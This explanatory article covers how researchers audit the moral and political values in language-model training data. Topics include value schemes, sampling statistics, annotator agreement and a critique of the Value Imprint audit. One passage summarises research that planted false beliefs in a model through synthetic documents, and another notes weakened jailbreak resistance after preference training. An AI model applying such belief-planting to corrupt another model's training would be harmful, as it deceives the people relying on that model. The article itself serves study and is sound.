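# Auditing the Values in Training Data Before a Model Learns From It

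## What a value audit of training data is

A value audit of training data measures the views about right and wrong, good and bad, and proper conduct that a dataset contains or implies, before anyone trains a language model on it. A language model is a program that learns to continue text by predicting it piece by piece, and most of what it can do comes from the text it learned from. That text includes moral judgments, political leanings, examples of conduct that its writers approve or condemn, and descriptions of how AI systems behave. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) calls the analysis of training data in general "data audits" and identifies developers' frequent refusal to share their data as the main obstacle. Outside auditors therefore work mostly on models whose makers publish everything. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues,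 2024), an early audit of values, examined the example conversations that developers use to tune chatbots.

### What counts as normative content

Suppose a dataset contains this reader's comment from a local news site:

> The council finally found its backbone and shut the Mill Street shelter. Decent people pay their own way. My neighbour and I used to photograph the queue outside and post the pictures, like everyone on our road. Write to your councillor and thank her.

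The comment reports one public fact, that the council closed a shelter. Most of the rest is normative content, meaning anything that states or implies how people, institutions or AI systems ought to act, or what is good or bad. The second sentence is an outright moral claim. "Found its backbone" both describes a decision and praises it. The normative content about the photographs is harder to notice, because the writer neither defends nor recommends taking them. "Like everyone on our road" presents the habit as ordinary, and a reader who knew nothing else about the place would conclude that this is how neighbours behave. The last sentence is an instruction. A search for "should", "wrong" or "immoral" would miss the whole comment.

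The line between description and judgment is partly a matter of judgment. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev et al., 2025) sorted training documents by political leaning and found this line hard to draw in texts about how a country raises its taxes. Such a text reads as plain information until the writer begins to dwell on the system's inefficiencies, a very small change of wording that arguably makes it ideological. Because even experts struggle to draw the line consistently, the paper put apolitical, balanced and centrist texts into a single "neutral" class. Every auditor has to choose some such rule, and the reported prevalence (the share of documents with a given label) will depend on it.

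### Mention and endorsement

Now suppose another reader replies: "'Decent people pay their own way' is what they told my father the year the mill closed." Both comments contain the same six words, but the first writer endorses the claim and the second quotes it in order to object.

Philosophers have long distinguished using words from mentioning them. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) shows that software can miss this distinction. The paper uses pairs in which one person posts something hateful or false and another answers it. In one pair, the post calls a vaccine an experimental gene therapy and the reply repeats the phrase to say that it is inaccurate. Across 1,826 pairs, the longest run of words shared by a post and its reply averaged 3.4 words, so a word list will often flag both. GPT-4, then among the best models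 available, did better than a word list could but still mistook 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation for statements of the view they were attacking. Models have improved a great deal since, so those rates are out of date, but the direction of the error still matters to an auditor. A method that makes this error counts a view's critics among its supporters, so it will most overstate support for the views that attract the most criticism.

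Writers can use words without endorsing them. Quotation is the easiest case, but a novelist may also give a cruel line to a villain, and a sarcastic commenter writes the opposite of what she means. A codebook, the written rules that people or software use to assign labels, therefore needs a separate entry for the writer's attitude.

A model learns from every token it predicts, including quotations, so endorsements are not the only text that affects it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated a false fact as true, for instance that cooks bake cakes at 450°F, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The model then applied such facts in tasks that never mentioned them directly, like writing code for a smart oven. Telling the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common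 sense weakened the belief only slightly, though beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge of the world were more fragile. All of the synthetic documents endorsed their claim, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model learns from text that quotes a claim in order to reject it. It also tested only factual claims, and models may learn moral claims differently. Until both points are settled, an auditor does best to keep separate counts of mentions and endorsements.

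### The stages of training and their data

Developers train a model in stages, and the data differ so much between stages that no single auditing method works for all of them. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good public example because in *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe and release the data for every stage.

Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) of general text, which for Olmo 3 meant up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code, mathematics and encyclopaedia articles. The shelter comment belongs to this stage. Normative content here is sparse and scattered, and was mostly written without a model in mind. Ceron and colleagues sampled four large datasets from this stage and the next, left out the code and mathematics, and classified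 an average of 5.4% of documents as leaning left or right. Politics is only one kind of normative content, so the share of documents with any normative content is presumably much higher.

Pretraining data also increasingly includes text written by models. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Institute of Foundation Models, 2026) describes a family of six open models for which the team's own pipelines generated about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic pretraining text. The values in such text depend partly on the model that generated it and on the prompts its developers wrote, so those prompts are worth reading too.

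Midtraining is a shorter stage that uses selected, higher-quality text. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, about 6% of which were instruction data (requests paired with answers), amounting to some 16 million documents. These stages produce the base model, which developers have yet to turn into an assistant. The base model has already learned from many examples of how an assistant replies, so an auditor who treats it as a product of web text alone will be mistaken.

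Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates example answers, and the normative content lies largely in whether those answers refuse, warn, moralise, or give an opinion when asked for one. The set for Olmo 3's chat model has about 2.15 million prompts, and roughly 110,000 of them (one in twenty) come from three collections that the developers list under "safety". Some value judgments at this stage are deletions, which an auditor who looks only at the remaining data will not see. Ettinger and colleagues removed examples whose reasoning reflected "Chinese political values", and they list this rule alongside filters for excessive repetition and unclear licences.

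Preference data have to be read differently, by comparing answers. Each item is a prompt with two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to make the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. Suppose a user asks whether it is wrong to take pens home from the office. Both answers say that it is mildly wrong, but only the rejected one adds a paragraph on integrity. This pair trains the model to moralise less, but someone who read only the chosen answer would record a lesson about honesty.

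Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from a standard result that makes the point exact. The best model under this kind of training is

π\*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

where x is the prompt, y an answer, π₀ the model before this stage, r a reward (a score for how desirable the answer is), and β a number that sets how closely the new model must stay to the old one. They then treat r as a sum of terms, one for each concept an answer may express, such as formality or flattery. That step assumes that the concepts vary independently, which real ones seldom quite do. A concept that chosen and rejected answers express equally cannot help to tell them apart, so the pairs give no reason to reward it. Normative content in preference data therefore lies in the difference between the two answers.

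Often nobody chose that difference for its values. For many of the roughly 260,000 preference prompts behind Olmo 3's chat model, the developers took the chosen answer from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model of the same family. The chat model learns from whatever differs between the two, including length, which the developers noticed and limited. Bhalla and colleagues found that models trained on Dolci, the preference data released with Olmo 3, resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) less well than they had after SFT. A tenth of the chat model's preference prompts come from the same three safety collections, so an auditor who went by the source of the prompts would have wrongly predicted the data's effect on jailbreak resistance.

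Some recent models are trained with few or no preference pairs. The developers of K2-Horizon trained the largest model with reinforcement learning in five domains, followed by SFT. During reinforcement learning, the model acts in a simulated environment and a program called a verifier scores the outcome. The developers used pairs only for two of the smaller models, to stop them from repeating themselves. Reinforcement learning leaves no fixed set of answers to audit in advance, but an auditor can read the tasks and the scoring rules. These also reflect judgments about how a model should behave. For example, one of the five domains includes teaching the model when to abstain from answering.

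An auditor can read the training data, search it using embeddings, or examine a model's activations. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or a whole text, and similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. An auditor can use embeddings to find documents that resemble the shelter comment even when they share no words with it. Activations are the numbers inside a model while it processes a text. They differ between models, so they can show how a particular model represents a document, which may not be how a person reads it. Bhalla and colleagues found their concepts by testing which patterns in a model's activations separate the chosen answers from the rejected ones.

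### How researchers measure a trained model's values

An audit is useful only if it helps predict the trained model's values, so the auditor has to know what counts as those values. In practice, researchers measure them with test scores, and they use three main kinds of test.

A forced-choice test makes the model pick one of two options in a dilemma. The answers are easy to quantify but can depend on irrelevant details. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) put 18 value dilemmas to eight models in Korean and then in English. Changing the language alone moved the models' average profile by about 0.20 and flipped two to six choices. *GYROval* (2026), itself a test built on two-option scenarios, reviews a disagreement about whether such choices reflect anything stable. Some researchers have found that the answers move towards chance once they correct for the order and labelling of the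 options, while others find that multiple-choice and open-ended answers roughly agree.

Survey agreement works like an opinion poll. Ceron and colleagues took 239 policy statements from European voting-advice websites and asked models to agree or disagree with each one, using six wordings and twelve different instructions, with thirty repetitions of each combination. They average the resulting 2,160 answers per statement into a stance between −1 and 1 on each of eight policy issues. A score near zero means that the model's answers switch between the two sides. The repetition is useful because a single set-up can mislead. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) put World Values Survey questions to models and compared their answers with those of people in five countries. Letting a model reason before it answered, or sampling its answers at random instead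 of always taking the most likely one, changed the results significantly. Depending on the set-up, the method could make models look either more or less like people than they are.

The third kind lets the model write freely and has a judge, usually another language model, score the answer. This comes closest to ordinary use, but the results depend heavily on which questions the researchers ask. When Bhalla and colleagues counted how often a model's answers showed traits such as overconfidence, the rate often differed between two sets of prompts. The results also depend on the judge's rules. Slocum and colleagues threw out answers that their judge found ambiguous, which is reasonable for a question of fact. For a moral question, the same rule would throw out every answer that declines to take a side, even though the developer may want the model to decline.

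An audit that predicts "a more conservative model" has therefore predicted very little until it names the test.

### Auditing before training and tracing afterwards

By testing the finished model, a developer can learn what values it shows on that test, but not where they came from. Testing at that stage also comes late. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training their larger Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million at rental prices. Post-training began only after 47 of those days. A developer who finds a fault in the pretraining text at that point must either pay to redo much of the work or try to train the fault away.

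Tracing, which researchers call training data attribution, starts from a behaviour someone has already noticed and ranks the training examples by how much each contributed to it. This is useful for fixing a known fault, but it requires a trained model and a behaviour to explain. Some examples will also rank highest whatever the data are like, so finding one document that pushed a model towards flattery does not show that the dataset as a whole leans that way. A value audit examines the dataset before training to predict what a model would learn from it, and may turn up things nobody had thought to test for. The phrase "training data auditing" also has another meaning. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) is about working out whether a model has trained on particular texts, such as copyrighted books.

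Whether a value audit is worth doing depends on whether people or software can measure the normative content of a dataset reliably, and whether changing that content changes the model's values as intended. Ceron and colleagues compared the stances in training data with the stances of the models trained on them, over their eight policy issues, and found a correlation of 0.88. A correlation that high would be unlikely if the measurement were worthless. But the pretraining datasets also contained very similar stances to one another, so the correlation probably owes more to differences between issues (welfare against policing, say) than to differences between datasets. It is therefore weak evidence of what a model would have become on other data. Finding that out requires changing the data and training the model again.

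## Choosing which values to look for and which documents to read

Before labelling anything, an auditor needs a value scheme (a list of the values or positions to look for, with a definition of each) and a sample of documents. A poor choice of either can spoil an audit even if the labelling is careful. The shelter comment, with its line about decent people and its photographs of the queue, is a good test of a scheme because common schemes pick out different parts of it.

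### Moral foundations theory

Much of the research on moral language uses moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that traces moral judgment to a small set of intuitions that each culture develops in its own way. The original set was care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Atari, Haidt and colleagues split fairness into equality and proportionality. Their six foundations are care (avoiding physical and emotional harm to another person), equality (equal treatment and equal outcomes), proportionality (rewarding people by merit or contribution), loyalty (cooperating with one's own group and competing with other groups), authority (deferring to legitimate authorities and defending traditions) and purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination).

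"Decent people pay their own way" is a claim about proportionality, while the reply that everyone deserves a bed is a claim about equality. An annotator using the older list would have to label both as fairness, so the audit would find plenty of fairness but miss the disagreement. Atari and colleagues found that conservatives tend to score higher on proportionality and liberals on equality, though the two aren't opposites and many people care about both.

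In *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022) turned the six foundations into a codebook for online comments. Their annotators labelled the concern a writer voiced, whether or not the writer used moral words. They used another label, "thin morality", for comments that call something good or bad without appealing to any foundation. It was the most common label, applied to 2,414 of 16,123 comments, compared with 2,032 for care and 323 for purity. Some comments remained ambiguous. A writer who calls what is going on with abortion "reprehensible" may be defending women's equality or objecting to abortion as impure, and the annotator can't tell which without knowing who wrote the comment.

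This scheme misses the photographs in the shelter comment. The writer expresses no concern for the people in the queue, so the annotator has nothing to label. The scheme also has no obvious label for the praise of "backbone". Atari and colleagues mention a rival list of seven foundations that includes bravery but leaves out purity.

Critics have raised two objections to the theory, the first about measurement. A person should give similar answers to questions meant to measure the same foundation, but on the original questionnaire people often didn't, especially outside the West. Atari and colleagues accept this criticism and wrote a new questionnaire using data from 25 populations. It performed well in almost all of them. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, kept the old questionnaire and found that seven foundations fitted the answers better than five, with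 purity separate from sanctity and loyalty to clan separate from loyalty to country. The theory's founders can accept such results because they never claimed that their list was complete. An auditor can tolerate an incomplete list, since a label only has to be clear and useful.

The deeper objection is that all morality is about harm. *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Schein and Gray, 2017) argues that people condemn an act when they see someone intentionally damaging a vulnerable victim, and that they disagree because they perceive harm differently. *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* (Womick, Kubin and colleagues) reports twelve studies in which beliefs about who is vulnerable usually explained the link between politics and moral judgment better than the moral foundations did. Purity has fared worst of the foundations. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* (Gray, DiMaggio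 and colleagues, 2022) reviews the research and counts about nine meanings of the word, from respecting God to not eating gross things, which have little in common except that violating them doesn't obviously harm another person.

Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and Peter Ditto had answered an earlier version of the harm argument on the blog of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. They argued that if "harm" includes damage to souls and to authority, the theory only shifts the question to why people see harm in different places. They also objected that the supporting experiments were small (79 to 111 participants) and counted moderates as conservatives. But they conceded that judgments of harm are more common than other moral judgments, certainly in Western cultures. Some later evidence favours treating purity as separate from harm. In *The relevance of moral norms in distinct relational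 contexts*, participants judged defiling oneself to be worse than harming oneself, but defiling others to be no worse than harming them.

Much of this dispute is about mechanisms in the mind, which an auditor of text doesn't have to settle. Gray and colleagues find strong evidence that purity matters in moral rhetoric. Their nine meanings of purity are still a practical problem, because two annotators can follow the same vague definition and count different things. The codebook should state which meanings qualify. The work on vulnerability suggests that it would also be useful to record whom the text presents as a victim. The shelter comment doesn't present anyone in the queue as a victim.

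### Schwartz's basic values

Shalom Schwartz defines basic values as goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and guide a person's or group's life. His original ten are self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (excitement and novelty), hedonism (pleasure), achievement (success by social standards), power (status and control over people and resources), security (safety and stability), conformity (not upsetting others or breaking norms), tradition (respect for the customs of one's culture or religion), benevolence (the welfare of people close to one) and universalism (tolerance, and the welfare of all people and of nature). He arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones further apart.

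In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012), Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues divided the same circle into 19 values. They cite a study in Italy, Spain and Germany to show why finer divisions can help. Concern for the security of society strongly predicted the belief that immigration has bad consequences, while concern for one's own safety didn't predict it at all. An auditor with a single "security" label couldn't tell these two concerns apart. Labels are also easier to merge than to split, because splitting them would mean labelling the text again. GESIS's *Human Value Classification with pyvalues* (2026), a tutorial on software that labels text with these values, shows how to convert scores for the 19 values into scores for 12 or 10.

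In the shelter comment, "pay their own way" probably belongs under self-direction, where Schwartz's survey puts self-reliance. No value on the list quite captures the suggestion that people who don't pay deserve less. The photographs do involve one of the 19 values, "face", which means protecting one's public image and avoiding humiliation. Posting pictures of people queuing for a shelter clearly goes against it. Some of the classifiers that GESIS describes could record this, because they also label whether a text presents a situation that fulfils a value ("attained") or goes against it ("constrained"). These labels leave out the writer's attitude, so a journalist exposing the practice would get the same label as a neighbour who enjoyed it.

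Schwartz acknowledged in 1992 that the boundaries between the values are arbitrary, and has compared the values to the colours of a continuous spectrum. He argues that some divisions are still more useful than others. Schwartz and colleagues distinguished all 19 values in a study of 6,059 people from ten countries, but other tests have been less successful. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reviews studies of a 21-question version of his questionnaire used across Europe, which could separate only seven values and may not allow meaningful comparisons of national averages. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* describes earlier validation results from China as inconsistent. An annotator has less information in one sentence than in a completed questionnaire, so neighbouring values are likely to be hard to tell apart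 in text as well.

The theory's defenders can also cite evidence of its predictive power. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* (Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio, 2018) set out to compare seven ways of measuring values but dropped four as unreliable. Of the remaining three, the 19-value questionnaire best predicted prosocial behaviour, mental health and pro-environmental behaviour. The analysis covered 236 psychology students at one university, 212 of them women. Also, a scheme that predicts what students do isn't necessarily the best one for describing documents.

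### A political axis, or a list drawn from the data

A left-right axis is much simpler. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that it simplifies political opinion but defend it as a standard tool for analysing text at scale. An annotator would probably mark the shelter comment as right-leaning. That label is enough for an audit of political balance, but it can cover quite different moral views. *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* summarises research in which progressives put care and especially equality first, while conservatives treated all six foundations as important. One right-leaning document may therefore appeal to merit and another to purity. The sentence about the photographs, taken alone, would count as neutral.

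An open list starts from the documents. The auditor reads a few hundred without a preset scheme, notes in plain words what each one presents as good, bad or normal, merges similar notes, and defines the entries that remain. The auditor then tests the list by labeling new documents, because it is bound to fit the ones it came from. This method could produce an entry like "posting pictures of poor people is normal". It also suits the behavior of AI assistants, such as flattering users or refusing requests, which psychologists didn't have in mind when they designed their schemes. However, another auditor might write a different list, and datasets with different lists are hard to compare.

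Psychologists have had a similar argument over lists of values drawn from a language's vocabulary. Boele De Raad and colleagues used such lists from three countries to capture both shared values and those peculiar to each culture. They saw problems in starting from a theory, which Schwartz largely dismissed in *Theory-driven versus lexical approaches to value structures*. De Raad, Timmerman and colleagues (2017) replied to his objections point by point in *The Psycho-Lexical Approach in Exploring the Field of Values*. An auditor can combine the two approaches by using a fixed scheme for comparison and adding a short open list for values it misses.

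### Drawing a random sample

Pretraining datasets are too large for most auditors to label in full. In a uniform sample every document has the same chance of selection, so the prevalence in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the prevalence in the dataset. Taking the first 10,000 documents won't do, since a file may group them by source or date. Reservoir sampling draws a uniform sample of n documents in one pass, even if the auditor doesn't know how many there are:

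1. Put the first n documents in the sample.
2. For each later document, number i in the sequence, draw a random whole number from 1 to i.
3. If that number is n or less, put the new document in that place in the sample and discard the one it replaces. Otherwise, skip the new document.
4. Stop at the end of the dataset.

Document i enters the sample with probability n/i. At the next step it keeps its place with probability i/(i + 1), then (i + 1)/(i + 2), and so on. With N documents in total, its chance of being in the final sample is

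n/i × i/(i + 1) × … × (N − 1)/N = n/N

which is the same for every document. (The first n documents start with a probability of 1 and end with the same result.)

Ceron and colleagues used this method and checked it by drawing two samples from one pretraining dataset. They classified 4.1% of documents as left-leaning and 1.5% as right-leaning in a sample of 100,000, and 4.3% and 1.6% in a sample of 200,000. The similar results suggest that chance had little effect, but they don't rule out classifier errors, which would affect both samples alike.

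### How many documents to read

The standard error measures how far an estimate typically strays from the truth by chance. For a trait with prevalence p in a uniform sample of n documents, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose 5% of 2,000 sampled documents moralise about poverty. The standard error is about 0.5 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, from 4% to 6%. Halving the error takes four times as many documents. The formula doesn't include the size of the dataset, so a sample of 2,000 is about as informative for a dataset of a billion documents as for one of a million.

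Rare traits need much larger samples. Suppose that one document in 10,000 recommends humiliating homeless people. A sample of 2,000 has an 82% chance of containing no such document, so an auditor might wrongly conclude that the dataset has none. If a fraction p of documents has a trait, the chance that a sample of n documents misses it entirely is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, so the auditor needs about 30,000 documents for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of this trait.

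By the same rule, if an auditor reads 30,000 documents and finds no case, the prevalence is probably below one in 10,000. A dataset of a billion documents could still contain nearly 100,000 cases. That is more than twice the number of documents Slocum and colleagues used to implant a false belief, though theirs made up a much larger share of the training data.

Finding one case also takes far fewer documents than estimating how many there are. A sample of 30,000 documents would contain three cases on average, and an estimate based on it would have a standard error of more than half its value. Reducing that error to a tenth of the estimate would take about a million documents.

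### Sampling by source and weighting by exposure

An auditor can often do better by choosing where to look. In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the dataset into groups, samples each one separately, and weights each group's results by its share of the dataset. Dividing by source is a natural choice, but it requires records of where the documents came from. Ceron and colleagues found that The Pile, an open pretraining dataset, doesn't list its documents' web domains.

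Moral comments were too rare for a purely random sample, so Trager and colleagues used software to score each comment's similarity to a list of moral words. They drew half the sample from roughly the top 5% of scores and half from the rest. This is a good way to collect examples, but the raw counts overstate how common moral language is. If 60% of the high-scoring half and 10% of the other half carry some label, the raw prevalence is 35%, while the correct estimate is 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 10% = 12.5%.

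Even a correct count of documents can misrepresent what a model learns from, because developers may repeat sources that they consider valuable. Suppose that an advice forum supplies 2% of a dataset's documents, and that 30% of its posts shame poor people, compared with 1% of documents elsewhere. The prevalence by document is

0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 1% ≈ 1.6%

Now suppose that the model sees each forum post five times during training and everything else once. For every 100 documents in the dataset, it sees 10 forum posts and 98 others, so the forum's share rises from 2% to 10/108, or about 9.3%. The exposure-weighted prevalence is

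(0.10 × 30% + 0.98 × 1%) / 1.08 ≈ 3.7%

which is more than double the first figure. Length matters too, since a model learns from tokens. If forum posts are also three times as long as other documents, and shaming posts are no longer or shorter than others from the same source, about 7.8% of the tokens the model sees come from documents that shame poor people.

With weighting, reading more of the forum makes the estimate more precise. A uniform sample of 2,000 documents would include about 40 forum posts, and the standard error of the 3.7% estimate would be about 0.7 percentage points. Reading 1,000 forum posts and 1,000 other documents takes the same number of labels and reduces the standard error to about 0.3 points.

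Exposure counts what the model is trained on, including repeats, but five repetitions may not have five times the effect of one. To calculate exposure, an auditor needs the developer's figures for how often each source appears in training. Without them, the auditor can report prevalence by document and show how much plausible rates of repetition would change it.

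## Having people label the values in a dataset

After choosing a value scheme and a sample, an auditor needs people to read the documents and label them. An audit that will later rely on software also needs these labels, because there is little else to check the software against. The auditor usually writes a codebook, trains the annotators, has them all label the same batch independently, measures how much they agree, revises the codebook, and repeats the process with a new batch. When agreement is good enough or has stopped improving, the annotators divide up the remaining documents.

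### Writing the codebook and training the annotators

A definition of each value isn't enough, because most of the trouble comes from borderline cases. An auditor who wanted to count documents like the shelter comment might write this entry:

> **Approves of shaming poor people.** Apply this label if the writer shames people for being poor, praises others for doing so, or treats it as ordinary. Do not apply it if the writer describes or quotes such shaming to object to it. If you can't tell what the writer thinks, choose "unclear".

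The label applies to the neighbour who photographs the queue, because of the words "treats it as ordinary", but not to the reader who quotes "Decent people pay their own way" to object to it.

The codebook that Trager and colleagues wrote for Reddit comments settles many such cases in advance. The word "fairly" doesn't count towards equality when it only means "rather". A hashtag can help settle a doubtful case but is never enough on its own, so a post about having fries with a drink gets no label just because it ends in "#Equality". Annotators judge each comment without reading the post it answers, mainly because the posts are long. Because they lack that context, they also rate their confidence on three levels.

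Training took two months. Trager and colleagues started with 27 undergraduates, who attended lectures, discussed readings and practised labelling. They kept the five who did best on agreement and commitment, and at least three of those five labelled each comment.

### Measuring agreement with Krippendorff's alpha

Two annotators who hardly ever use a label will agree on nearly every document, so the percentage of agreement means little by itself. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

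α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ, the observed disagreement, is the share of pairs of labels on the same document that differ. Dₑ, the expected disagreement, is the share that would differ among random pairs drawn from all the labels. Alpha is 1 if the annotators always agree, about 0 if they agree no more often than chance, and negative if they agree less often than that. It works for any number of annotators, even if some of them skipped documents.

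Suppose two annotators apply the entry above to ten comments. Both say yes to two comments and no to six, and they split on the remaining two, so Dₒ is 0.2. Between them they have given 20 labels, 6 yes and 14 no. The chance that two labels drawn at random from those 20 differ is

Dₑ = (2 × 6 × 14)/(20 × 19) ≈ 0.44

and alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.44, or about 0.55. The annotators agreed on 80% of the comments, yet they fall well short of the 0.8 that Klaus Krippendorff recommends before relying on labels. He allows tentative conclusions from about 0.67.

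When a label is rare, annotators can agree on almost every item and still have a low alpha. Suppose two annotators read the same 100 comments and each marks one, but not the same one. They agree on 98% of the comments, yet alpha is slightly below zero. Real datasets come close to this. In *SQuARe* (2023), a collection of sensitive questions and acceptable answers, all the annotators agreed on 98.22% of cases in one task, but alpha was only 0.13.

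Some researchers respond by switching to a measure called prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK:

PABAK = (k × Pₒ − 1)/(k − 1)

where Pₒ is the proportion of agreement and k the number of possible labels. For the 100 comments it comes to 0.96. *RupeeBias* (2026) uses it for a check on translations, nearly all of which the validators found acceptable. It makes sense there, because the common answer was the one that mattered. An auditor is usually interested in the rare label, and then the low alpha is the more useful figure, since the annotators never once agreed on a comment that qualified. A simple supplement is to take the documents that at least one annotator marked and report how many of them both marked. That is two out of four in the first example and none out of two in the second.

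The same problem affects the published agreement figures for the Reddit corpus. Trager and colleagues report mostly low values of Fleiss's kappa (an older measure that also corrects for chance) and medium to high values of PABAK. They attribute the low kappas to the rarity of moral language. But only about 2% of the corpus is labelled purity, and if two annotators each gave that label to a random 2% of comments, they would agree on 96% of comments and score a PABAK of 0.92. A high PABAK for a rare foundation is therefore poor evidence that the annotators recognised it in the same comments.

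### Value Imprint

*Value Imprint*, the early audit of data used to tune chatbots, followed all of these steps. To build a value scheme, Obi and colleagues searched nine journals, mostly in philosophy and ethics, for the phrase "human value" and collected 2,361 articles. They removed duplicates, articles they couldn't open, items that weren't research, and the many that were unrelated to AI, which left 120. They identified the main value each one discussed and grouped these values into seven categories.

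Five researchers from India, Nigeria, Pakistan and the United States, all at one American university, then labelled a random sample from hh-rlhf, a dataset in which people had picked the better of two chatbot replies. After several rounds of discussion and trial labelling, they each labelled the same 200 items independently and reached an alpha of 0.85. They went on to label 6,501 items with one value each, and settled later disagreements by discussion, by refining the codebook or by asking a third annotator.

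| Value | A request that received this label | Share of items |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | Where to get a flu vaccination | 36.96% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | Which branch of the military is largest | 30.75% |
| Duty and accountability | Robbing a dentist | 9.52% |
| Civility and tolerance | Making society less beneficial to women | 7.61% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | Being more comfortable around people | 6.09% |
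| Well-being and peace | Losing ten pounds quickly | 5.94% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | Buying a slave | 3.12% |

Obi and colleagues used four-fifths of these labels to train RoBERTa, a small language model often adapted for sorting text. It labelled about 80% of the remaining fifth correctly, and when people checked 500 of its later outputs, 84% were correct. They ran it on all of hh-rlhf and on two more datasets, WebGPT Comparisons, which holds questions with pairs of answers, and Alpaca GPT-4, which holds instructions with answers by GPT-4. The most common value in every dataset was wisdom and knowledge, with 78.17% of WebGPT and 66.56% of Alpaca. Justice was the least common, with 1.76% of hh-rlhf, 0.17% of Alpaca and 0.04% of WebGPT. They concluded that such datasets favour useful information over prosocial and civic values, which they consider a concern, especially for models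 that will be used in medicine or law enforcement.

An alpha of 0.85 is high for this kind of work. If the 200 shared items had the same mix of labels as the full sample, any two annotators differed on only about 11% of them. But only about six items would have concerned justice, far too few to show whether the annotators agreed on what justice is. The overall alpha depends mostly on the two largest categories.

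### Is information seeking a value?

Those two categories cover 68% of the labelled items, so the main finding depends on whether they are values. Obi and colleagues defend them as suited to AI, arguing that Schwartz's values describe general human motives and don't translate directly into what an assistant does, while the pursuit of knowledge is central to it. This is a fair defence of knowledge, which many people value for its own sake. It is harder to accept for information seeking, which the codebook defines as wanting information for immediate, practical use. Asking where to get a flu vaccination is a type of request, and the label would be the same whether the reply was honest or careless, and whether it respected the person's choice or lectured them about vaccines.

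The other categories also seem to follow the topic of a conversation more than the attitude in it. When a user asked how to make society less beneficial to women, the reply that people preferred suggested redefining women as "Wombo". Obi and colleagues cite this as an example of unethical content in the data, but they count it under civility and tolerance, along with replies that decline to insult ethnic groups. The 7.61% is therefore the share of conversations in which civility was at issue, including some that were very uncivil.

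If the two information categories are types of request rather than values, the remaining 2,099 items are a better base for comparing values. Justice makes up 9.7% of those items, compared with 3.12% of the full dataset, and duty makes up 29.5%. Justice is still the smallest category, but much of its apparent scarcity came from including requests for directions and trivia in the total.

Pooling chosen and rejected replies is a more serious weakness, because preference training teaches a model the difference between them. The classifier's totals for the two sides of hh-rlhf are almost identical: 33.84% and 33.71% for wisdom and knowledge, 31.71% and 31.82% for information seeking, and 1.76% for justice on both. One would expect this if the labels depend on the request, since both replies answer the same one. Differences within pairs might also cancel out in the totals, but Obi and colleagues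 don't compare the two labels pair by pair. For WebGPT, they used only the first answer to each question, whether or not people had preferred it.

Obi and colleagues also limited the classifier's input to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. The two conversations in an hh-rlhf pair are the same up to the final reply, so if the classifier kept the beginning of each text, as such programs normally do, it often received identical input for both. The annotators also didn't label any WebGPT or Alpaca items for training the classifier. Its figure for justice in WebGPT amounts to about eight of 19,578 answers, so a few errors could double it or reduce it to zero.

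Giving each item only one label hides values that tend to appear together. In one hh-rlhf conversation, a user argued that hitting a dog was no different from hitting a PlayStation, and the reply mentioned both the law and reasons why hurting a dog might be wrong. The annotators labeled the reply as justice, so its appeal to the law was not counted under duty. Obi and colleagues acknowledge that items often express several values and that picking the dominant one is subjective.

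Later work avoids some of these problems. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) records the values in the chosen and rejected replies separately and allows several for each. For each of 66 values, *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) estimates the probability that someone committed to that value would prefer reply A, prefer reply B, or have no preference. On the flu question, "no preference" would presumably be the most likely answer for most values, which is the right result. Both papers used language models as labellers, but human annotators could answer the same questions on a smaller sample.

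### Why a team trained together agrees more

Other teams that labelled moral content have mostly agreed less than the five behind *Value Imprint*. The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, which predates the related Reddit corpus, contains 35,108 tweets, each labelled by three to eight of 23 trained annotators. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) reports low to moderate agreement, measured by alpha, on every foundation, with the lowest on authority, loyalty and purity. In *That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of the moral foundations of "canceling", alpha was 0.50 when annotators judged a text's stance and 0.22 when they judged how acceptable it was.

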